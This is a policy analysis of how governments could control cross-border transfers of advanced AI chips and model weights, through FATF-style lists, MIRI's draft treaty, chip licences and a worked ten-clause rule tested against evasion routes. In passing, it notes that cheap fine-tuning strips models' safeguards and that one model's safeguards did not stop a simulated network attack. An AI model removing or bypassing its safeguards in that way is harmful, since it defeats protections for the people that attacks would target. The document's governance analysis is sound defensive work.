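The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its assessors examine a country's laws against 40 recommendations and judge whether the authorities achieve 11 practical outcomes. The FATF puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" for increased monitoring, or on a "black list" in the worst cases. Trager and colleagues cite figures showing that compliance with the recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. They add that money laundering is hard to measure, so nobody knows how much of it the new laws prevented.

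The FATF does not ask its members to stop doing business with grey-listed countries, but banks and investors react anyway. In a working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average. Governments therefore work hard to get off the list. The United Arab Emirates was on it from March 2022 to February 2024, and left after increasing its investigations and prosecutions of money laundering.

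The pressure also has side effects. Checking every customer from a risky country costs money, so some banks drop them all, including charities and migrants who send money home. Governments can also use the standards as a pretext. Turkey cited FATF requirements in 2020 when it gave its interior ministry wider powers to inspect civil society groups and suspend their staff. The FATF put Turkey on the grey list the following year anyway and told it to avoid disrupting legitimate charities.

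An AI list could have similar effects. A cloud company might close every account in a country under review because vetting a small university there would cost more than the university pays. A government might also demand access to journalists' conversations with a chatbot and say that the international standard requires it.

### The Montreal Protocol's rule for non-parties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, bars its parties from trading those chemicals with states outside the treaty. The Basel Convention has a comparable rule for waste. But Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol lets parties trade with an outside state if a meeting of the parties finds that it fully complies with the phase-out and has submitted data to prove it. The outside state must also comply with the trade restrictions, so it cannot resell the chemicals to a country that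 ignores the treaty.

Under an equivalent rule for AI, a country could refuse to join an agreement, perhaps because it objected to how the members vote, and still buy chips. It would have to apply the same limits on training, report on its data centres and block onward transfers to countries that did not comply. It would have no vote on later changes to the standard.

Such a state would still depend on the members' goodwill, since they would decide whether it complied. Its data would also be harder to check than production figures from a few chemical plants, so the members would probably have to insist on inspections.

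The Montreal Protocol also called on its parties to consider banning imports of products made with the restricted chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a solvent that had since evaporated. In 1993 the parties decided that such a ban was not feasible. A ban on goods designed with uncertified AI would face the same difficulty, because the finished product may carry no trace of the model.

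### Chip exports with safety conditions

In April 2026, Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, proposed attaching the conditions to the chips. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that exporting governments should relax controls for manufacturers whose chips contain certified, tamper-resistant safety features, including licences that the chip itself can check. Manufacturers would get access to more markets, and regulators could monitor the chips wherever they went.

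Regional bodies under institutions such as the African Union, ASEAN (the association of Southeast Asian states) or Mercosur (the South American trade bloc) would verify compliance by checking signed records from the chips. They would also settle disputes and adapt the standards to local law. Gomes wants to keep rich countries from doing all the monitoring of chips that poorer countries use.

The consequences of violations would escalate. An operator would first have to fix the problem under closer monitoring. If it did not, it would lose its certification. Serious or repeated violations would go to a multilateral enforcement body, and participating governments could then restrict exports. This is less abrupt than removal from a country list, and it would let officials punish one data centre without cutting off others in the same country.

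The five countries that BIS marked as diversion risks in November 2026 would be an early test of the proposal, since four belong to ASEAN and the fifth, Brazil, belongs to Mercosur. A regional authority might get better access to a Malaysian data centre than American officials do, but it would have to report violations by one of its own members. ASEAN generally decides by consensus and avoids interfering in members' internal affairs, so the US government might not trust an ASEAN authority's findings.

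Gomes accepts that existing chips without these features will remain in use for years. He argues that regulation can start with new production, as it did for ozone-damaging chemicals, and cover a growing share of chips as old ones wear out. He also worries that governments could use the controls for surveillance or to shut down inconvenient research. He would therefore require several parties to authorise any remote restriction, and would have rules expire unless renewed.

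### Transfers under a draft treaty on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, believes that superintelligent AI built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty to prevent this. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility.

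The rules on transfer depend on the item and on whether the recipient is in a member state:

| Item | Within or between members | To non-members |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Unanimous approval by the treaty's Executive Council | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips and the equipment to make them | No restriction under this article | Authorisation needed |

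Even for transfers of AI chips between members, the sender would have to give a technical body 14 days' notice and wait for its approval. Inspectors could watch the transfer, and members would update their registers of large chip clusters at least every 90 days. A server sent from Japan to Brazil should therefore move from Japan's register to Brazil's.

The draft treats equipment more strictly than chips because a member might withdraw. Chips are useful for only a few years, but a country that joined, built a chip factory with imported machines, and then withdrew could keep producing chips for much longer. The Executive Council would therefore have to consider the risk of withdrawal as well as diversion. None of the American AI measures of 2025 and 2026 has an explicit test of this kind.

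Companies in non-member states could still rent chips inside member states, where inspectors would monitor their use. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could ban this access too if necessary. They also propose a special arrangement for Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's AI chips. Taiwan accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it could similarly accept AI inspections without becoming a member.

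Under this draft, a country would qualify for chips mainly by joining and admitting inspectors. The quality of its own AI regulator would matter less than under the IAIO proposal. The draft relies on inspectors at first because, by its estimate, secure monitoring built into chips may need another two to five years of development. That delay would also be a problem for Gomes's plan, which depends on such technology from the start.

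### Setting the standard and meeting it

Most of the people who know how to test advanced models work for a few companies, so any standard-setter would need those companies' help but would also have to resist their influence. Trager and colleagues suggest an independent non-profit organization or a public-private partnership as alternatives to a United Nations agency. Its board could reserve seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's board does for those with the most advanced nuclear technology, and could also include other states and civil society. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would initially be the only members of the Executive Council, and each could veto the technical body's decisions.

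The standard would also need frequent revision, so a state could fall below it without changing its law. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations three years from now would match one trained with 27 times as many today.

Neither the United States nor the EU would currently meet the IAIO's sample standard. The American executive order of June 2026 disclaims mandatory licensing. The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, ten times the sample threshold, but does not require a licence to train them. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) describes a code of practice accompanying the Act, under which developers must withhold a model if its risks are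 unacceptable. But the code is voluntary, and developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

If certification began immediately with that standard, the largest Western markets would have to ban each other's AI. To avoid this, the proposal suggests that governments first agree on minimum rules, build up their regulators and allow time before the trade restrictions apply. A small group of governments could also start first and admit others later, though the founders would probably write a standard they could already meet.

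Auditors would also struggle to see everything a state does with AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) excludes defence and national security partly because governments often leave their rules in these areas unpublished, so an outsider cannot tell a secret rule from a missing one. A certificate for civilian AI would have the same gap. A certified state could give an imported model to its army, and the auditors might have no right to ask how the army used it.

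### Open-weight models

Anyone can download an open-weight model, whether or not their country is certified. An import ban might discourage a company in a certified state from building such a model into a product it wants to sell, but would do little about private use. Certified states could prevent their own developers from publishing dangerous models, but they could not stop a developer in an uncertified state, and once that developer published a model, people in certified states could download it too.

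Gomes goes further and argues that restrictions can make matters worse by pushing users from monitored services to smuggled chips, offshore providers and models on their own computers. Some of his evidence is strong, such as an American prosecution of a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. He also cites a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their employees used prohibited AI tools, but this is weak evidence of how countries respond to export controls because it concerns workplace rules.

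Gomes's alternative is to let the weights circulate and control the chips that run them. This could work for large training runs and for services with millions of users, which need data centres. It would not reach a small model running on a laptop without the safety features. Research he cites found that ten training examples, costing under $0.20, were enough to compromise a model's safeguards, so the most worrying changes need hardly any computing power.

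MIRI accepts in its draft treaty that members cannot stop people from using weights that developers have already published. The draft would instead ban using more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further. This would hinder attempts to make an old model much more capable, which MIRI fears most, but would not stop someone from removing its safeguards. Open-weight models therefore undermine a treaty against superintelligence less than they undermine a rule meant to keep hacking tools away from criminals.

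### Negative findings against powerful states

The FATF's record suggests that powerful countries can escape the consequences of a bad assessment. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States the lowest rating for its rules on the transparency of company ownership, but the FATF did not put it on the grey list. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 over the invasion of Ukraine, without adding Russia to the grey or black list. The members decide by consensus, so it is hard to list a country if a few members firmly oppose it.

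Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the great powers' interests diverge more on AI than on aviation or nuclear power, and they expect some governments to use audits to look for rivals' technical secrets. Reserved seats on the board might persuade the United States and China to take part, but would also help them block an unwelcome finding. Trager and colleagues also suggest that states run their own assessments alongside the international ones, as the FAA does. American officials could then act on evidence about China that they would not share with the IAIO, although China would have little reason to accept their conclusions.

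Under MIRI's draft, the two governments would inspect each other, and inspectors from both would have to approve every training run above 10²² operations. Either government could therefore block a run without outvoting the other. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. MIRI responds to the objection that countries outside the treaty would continue by arguing that a coalition can be effective without universal membership if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Such a coalition could plausibly do without most countries, but not without the United States or China.

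### States left off the list

A list of certified states would exclude countries that nobody had examined yet as well as those that had failed, as the American list for nuclear technology does. The FATF's lists name only countries with serious weaknesses. This approach is fairer to countries awaiting assessment, but riskier if one of them is already a transit point.

Poorer states would find certification expensive. Few have staff who can test an advanced model or investigate a data centre, and many have little AI infrastructure. Gomes cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those countries have the graphics processors used for AI. A country may never get certified if it needs experience with data centres to qualify but can't import the chips for them without a certificate.

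Trager and colleagues reply that the IAIO could monitor companies directly for any state that asked, and the state would keep the power to impose penalties. The IAIO could also send experts to help build a regulator. They cite Kyrgyzstan, where a 2016 ICAO audit led Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States to send specialists, and other countries to donate training courses. Gomes proposes funding pilot projects through development banks and letting small countries pool their technical staff.

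This help would address a lack of expertise better than a lack of independence. A borrowed inspector can find a violation, but the local government still has to punish a company that may be its largest investor. Matching the duties to the risk could also lower the cost, since a country with no large data centres doesn't need a system to license them.

The FATF made a similar adjustment in 2024, after years of complaints that its lists mostly named poorer countries. Its listing process now gives priority to FATF members, high-income countries, and countries with large financial sectors. The FATF generally leaves the least developed countries out of the process unless they pose a significant risk, and it gives those it includes two years to improve before deciding whether to list them.

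## Drafting the conditions: a worked rule tested against ways around it

No government has yet published a test that a country can pass to receive advanced AI models. The ten clauses below, which no government has proposed, illustrate what such a rule could contain. They cover closed models that a regulator in country A, where the developer is based, has designated as dangerous enough to control.

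### Why most of the checks come before the transfer

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving AI models before release, recounts how the Food and Drug Administration sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and recovered the remaining 234 gallons. More than 100 people had died by then, but the recall ended the danger because no one could take the recovered medicine.

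Nobody can recall model weights in this way. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, says the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Training alone leaves many copies and saved versions on different machines, so even an honest company could not prove that it had deleted them all. A thief also needs much less hardware than the developer did, since training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips but running it takes a cluster of only a few.

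A provider keeps far more control over a model when it offers remote access than when it lets people download a copy. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that a provider of remote access can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, update safeguards, cut off a customer or withdraw the model, but has none of these powers over a downloaded copy. They add that because removing a model's safeguards costs so little, a safety test of the original reveals little about altered copies.

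A customer that loses remote access keeps the code it has already generated and any answers it has collected for distillation. But a regulator that approves the wrong customer can at least stop further harm by cutting off access, so it can approve remote access on weaker evidence than it would need to approve a release of weights.

### Three levels of access

The model rule therefore distinguishes three levels of access by how much control the supplier keeps.

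| Level | What the recipient gets | What A can do after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access | Answers from servers that an approved host runs | Have the host close the account at once |
| Sealed hardware | Encrypted weights on machines in its own building that the supplier controls | Refuse to renew the machines' licences and send staff to collect them |
| Local custody | A usable copy of the weights | Impose penalties and withhold later models |

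A hospital might want sealed hardware because the law does not let patient records leave the country. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes research on "secure weight modules", devices that would protect weights through their hardware. They would suit this level of access, but they are not yet an established product that a regulator could require.

Some of the conditions for local custody are easier to test. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a standard for protecting weights against the most capable attackers, keeps them in an isolated enclave within a single building. The enclave runs only authorised software and has no direct network link to other enclaves. Its outbound connections have a bandwidth limit, and larger transfers must leave on encrypted physical media. An inspector can measure a connection's bandwidth and compare the installed software with the authorised list. The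 standard leaves open how a developer could train one model across several sites under these limits.

Toh and Jain would instead set access according to a model's capability, autonomy, field of use and safety record. Their approach avoids strict controls on weak models. Regulators could use it to decide which models to designate, and then use the three levels to decide who may hold them.

### Chips that stop without a licence

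Sealed hardware gives A more control if its chips need regular permission to run. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest digital licences for exports to countries where theft or re-export is more likely. Each licence would allow a set amount of computation, a meter on the chip would count it, and the chip would slow down or stop when the allowance ran out. The licence would carry a serial number and the chip's identity, so the owner could not use it twice or on another chip.

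Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes one way to build this. Each chip would contain thousands of small security blocks. A block generates a random number, and the authority issues a signed licence valid only for that number. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops performing an essential function, such as routing data. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

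A stolen chip would stop by itself once its licence was used up, so the authority would not have to find it or send it a signal. If each licence covered a week of full use, a thief would get at most a week's computation. Under Petrie's design, the allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a thief who unplugged a server to move it would lose whatever was left.

None of this is ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, says off-switches still need research and cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to deploy widely. Developers could try to add licences to current chips through firmware, the built-in software that controls them. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers this very unlikely to withstand an attack by a state, although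 security cameras and other ways of revealing tampering might help. Better protection could also require changing the whole AI chip, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes as against manufacturers' commercial interests.

The signing keys would be another weakness. A thief could use them to issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to sign. That might also make the system more acceptable abroad. Ansari calls remote disablement politically speculative because many states would not accept a foreign off-switch.

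A chip licence does not protect weights that someone has already extracted, because the thief can run them on chips without the mechanism. So the machine would also have to keep the weights encrypted whenever they were outside its protected parts.

American legislation is less ambitious. In early December 2026, congressional leaders cleared the Chip Security Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The act would make it possible to locate exported chips but not to disable them, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Bill Foster, one of its sponsors, plans a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before going online.

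### What counts as a transfer and which countries qualify

> Clause 1. A transfer is any act that gives someone a copy of the model, the use of it, or control over a person who has either. A fine-tuned, quantized, distilled or renamed version counts as the same model.

The main alternative is to cover only copies of the weights. This would be easier to enforce and would spare millions of ordinary users, but it would not cover rented access or company takeovers. The broad definition needs a general permission for customers who use the model themselves and do not resell it.

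Regulators could also define derived models by the amount of computation used to train them. But Ansari lists known ways around such thresholds, including fine-tuning an existing model, transferring abilities from a larger one, and letting a model compute for longer when it answers. A test based on a model's origin avoids these problems, although origin is harder to prove.

> Clause 2. The regulator approves a country for one or more levels of access if the country has adequate oversight. The regulator publishes its reasons, and a country it refuses may apply again.

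"Adequate oversight" is too vague to apply without specific evidence, so the rule would define it by five requirements:

| Requirement | Evidence that counts | Evidence that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Power to inspect and to stop a deployment | A statute, and a drill in which a provider shut a model down on the regulator's order | A voluntary code |
| An independent, staffed regulator | Protection from dismissal, a secure budget and enough technical staff for the number of sites | An agency that exists on paper |
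| Incident reporting | A legal deadline, and records of reports and of what officials did about them | A telephone line nobody uses |
| Weight security | Attack tests and measured data limits at actual sites | A company's description of its own security |
| A record of enforcement | Numbers of inspections, violations and penalties | An absence of known violations |

A new regulator has no record of enforcement, so A could first approve its country for remote access and consider local custody after a few years. For local custody, A could also require some of the stronger measures that Barnett lists, such as outside audits, interviews with developers' staff, or inspectors who work permanently on site, as at American nuclear plants.

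A could instead approve countries because they are allies. An alliance is some evidence of whether a government is likely to use a model against A, which an inspection of data centres would not reveal. But it is little evidence of whether that government can stop a local company from selling a copy. A could still refuse a hostile government that passed all five tests, provided it openly gave hostility as the reason and did not present the refusal as a finding about oversight.

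### Evidence and approval of the recipient

> Clause 3. The country and the recipient must prove that they qualify, with evidence the regulator can check. Treaty membership and written promises are not enough by themselves.

A rebuttable presumption of safety would be cheaper than requiring applicants to prove safety, especially for poor countries. The argument for putting the burden of proof on applicants is that they have the records and can let inspectors into the buildings.

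The Chip Security Act offers a starting point for physical equipment. A July 2025 draft (House Rules Committee, 2025) accepts on-site audits, certificates from American companies that keep control of their chips, and location checks through a trusted server. The server sends the chip a message and times the chip's signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves the chip is near the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

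IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* compares video tours, inspector visits and location checks. A video tour costs less than a visit, but the operator can stage it or fake it with AI. Location checks provide almost continuous information, though not much while chips are in transit or storage. IAPS suggests starting with location checks and sending inspectors when something looks wrong.

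Companies have begun to collect some of this evidence. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will require some foreign cloud providers to use its location tool and will check customers' sites after delivery. The cost to government looks manageable. CBO (2026), the budget office of the US Congress, estimates that administering the chip security bill would take ten more employees and $12 million over 2026–2031. That money would not pay for testing models or inspecting how companies store weights. Location checks also cannot show where someone has sent a copied file.

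> Clause 4. Every reseller and every holder of weights or sealed hardware needs approval for a named model, site and level of access. In a country without approval, recipients may get only remote access, and they need individual permission for it.

A could approve only countries, which would be simpler but would not separate careful hosts from careless ones. It could instead rely only on facility audits, which would be fairer to good hosts in badly governed countries but would not restrain those countries' governments. Requiring both approvals is strict, so the rule lets good hosts in unapproved countries use the model without holding it.

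### Later recipients, owners and split orders

> Clause 5. A recipient may pass on access only to someone entitled to receive it, and must impose the same duties on that person, including this one. Nobody may pass on weights or sealed hardware without A's prior consent.

Back-to-back assurances alone would be quicker, while consent to every transfer would give A the most control. The clause uses assurances for remote access, where A can correct a mistake, and consent where a mistake could permanently release the weights.

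> Clause 6. A recipient does not qualify if restricted parties together own at least half of it, or if any of them controls it through votes, board seats, debt or contracts. It must identify its ultimate owners.

A test of ownership alone gives companies a clear number to apply. A test of control also covers a lender who can dictate decisions without owning shares, but it leaves more room for argument. The suspended American rule on affiliates is useful when ownership is only partly known. A seller who knows that a listed party owns some of a company, but not how much, must find out or apply for a licence, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). If several listed parties together own half, the strictest restriction on any of them applies to the whole company.

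> Clause 7. The regulator adds together the remote access of customers that share an owner, a source of funding or a project. Any transfer of weights needs approval, however small the quantity.

Counting each contract separately would reward anyone who splits an order, although it would be easier for customers, who may not know what related companies are buying. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud providers to count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the total approaches a limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. Since a customer can use several providers, the providers would have to send their totals to one authority. Small-order exemptions make no sense for model weights because a single copy is enough to make more.

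### Reporting, expiry and suspension

> Clause 8. Holders and resellers report every three months on where the weights are, who has access and any changes in ownership. They report suspected theft or diversion within 24 hours.

Companies could instead keep records and produce them on request. This costs less and avoids creating a central file on sensitive sites that hackers could steal, but regular reports let officials notice a pattern across several companies. The short deadline matters most for stolen weights, since Barnett thinks authorities might still stop them from spreading while only a limited group has them.

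> Clause 9. A country's approval lasts three years and a recipient's lasts one. Both end unless the regulator renews them.

Permanent approvals that A could revoke would make it easier to finance a data centre. Approvals that expire, as in G42's case, make the recipient seek renewal. But expiry has much less effect when the recipient holds the weights locally than when it uses the model remotely. A host whose approval has ended must delete the weights, and nobody can be sure that it has. The main pressure on the host is the loss of later models.

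> Clause 10. The regulator may suspend a transfer or approval at once if it has evidence of theft, diversion or a failure of oversight. The suspension must cover as few users as possible and ends after 30 days unless a court extends it.

A hearing before suspension would be fairer and would give customers time to switch to another system, but it would also give a thief time to finish the theft. The limits on suspension respond to the shutdown of June 2026. A promise to suspend only for security reasons would make the rule more attractive to countries that depend on A's models, although A could break that promise in a crisis.

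### One model in four countries

Suppose Alder, a developer in country A, supplies a designated model called Heron. Birch runs a data centre in country B, which has approval for local custody, and A allows Birch to hold the weights. Cedar, in country C, has approval to resell remote access from Birch's servers. Dogwood, a company in restricted country D, wants Heron.

Dogwood could try pass-through by having Cedar request its own copy of the weights and send it on. Birch would have to refuse, because C has approval only for remote access and A has not consented. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how chip smugglers often use a shell company or distributor that imports legally, relabels the goods, ships them on and disappears. A new trading company in C that tried this with weights would also fail, because it would have to show inspectors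 a secure site before it could receive them.

These checks assume that Birch is honest. A cap on Birch's outbound connection could make copying the weights over the network take months, during which someone might notice. But an employee who managed to attach a hard drive could copy the weights and carry them out. Guards, encryption and restrictions on who can use the machines make this harder, but none of them would help if Birch's managers were involved.

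To get remote access, Dogwood could pay a consultant in C to open an account with Cedar. The rule treats this as a transfer to Dogwood, so Cedar would break the rule if it knowingly allowed it. If the consultant lies, Cedar may learn the truth only from unusual use, such as millions of similar questions. Cedar can then close the account, but Dogwood keeps the answers it has already received.

Dogwood's next option is corporate restructuring. It could lend Cedar money in return for a veto over Cedar's management, without buying a share. The control test covers this, provided somebody reveals the loan. If Dogwood tried to buy Birch, the sale would count as a transfer and need A's consent beforehand. A could demand that Birch delete Heron before the sale, but could not confirm that Birch had kept no copy.

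Dogwood could also split its purchases among ten customers of Cedar. Cedar would have to add their usage together if they shared an owner or were working on the same project. The rule would probably fail if ten unrelated companies each paid with their own money and passed on the results privately. Dogwood would still have to find and trust ten partners, any of which might report it.

The hardest case is relabelling. Birch could fine-tune Heron, call the result Kestrel and sell it to Dogwood as its own work. The rule treats Kestrel as Heron, but A has to prove that one was made from the other. Investigators could ask Birch for its records of training Kestrel. If Birch had never bought enough computing power to train such a model, it would have trouble explaining where Kestrel came from. If Birch had instead trained Kestrel on Heron's answers, Kestrel would contain none of Heron's weights,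 and A would need Alder's logs to prove that Birch had collected the answers.

### How the risk compounds

Even if every participant is fairly reliable, a long chain may not be. Suppose that Alder, Birch, Cedar and Cedar's customer each honour the terms with a probability of 0.95, and that their behaviour is independent. The probability that all four do so is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81.

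The chance that at least one of the four breaks the terms is almost one in five. To bring the whole chain back to 95% reliability, each of them would have to be about 98.7% reliable.

The figure of 0.95 is invented, and independence is a strong assumption. If one cause, such as a corrupt auditor, made all four fail together, the chance that the chain held could be as high as 0.95, but one bribe would then defeat every check. A determined buyer will also look for the weakest participant, so using the average reliability of approved companies may be too optimistic.

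For weights, the number of chains also matters, because a leak from any one of them is enough to release the weights. With ten independent chains like this one, the chance that nobody breaks the terms is about 13%. Not every breach would release the weights, but this is a good reason to keep few copies. A could approve one well-guarded host for a whole region and have everyone else use remote access, though those users would then depend on that host.

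### Routes that stay open

Open-weight release is the largest gap, as it is in the certification proposals. Country A could forbid Alder from publishing Heron, but if a developer in country D publishes a comparable model, Dogwood no longer needs Birch or Cedar.

How much this matters depends on how good the published models are. In the simulated network attack described by Woodward and Rogoyski, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. So in July 2026, a control on closed models could still have denied an attacker a usefully more capable model. The model rule should follow the Diffusion Rule and exempt a model once anyone can download a better one.

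Gomes thinks fewer users would move to unmonitored systems if governments subsidised access to a monitored cloud service. This is a reason to make remote access to Heron cheap and quick to obtain, though doing so would not keep customers whose purpose is to avoid monitoring.

Other routes need no company's consent. Hackers working for D could steal the weights from Alder before any transfer, and B's government could seize Birch's copy under an emergency law. An engineer could take Alder's training methods to Dogwood.
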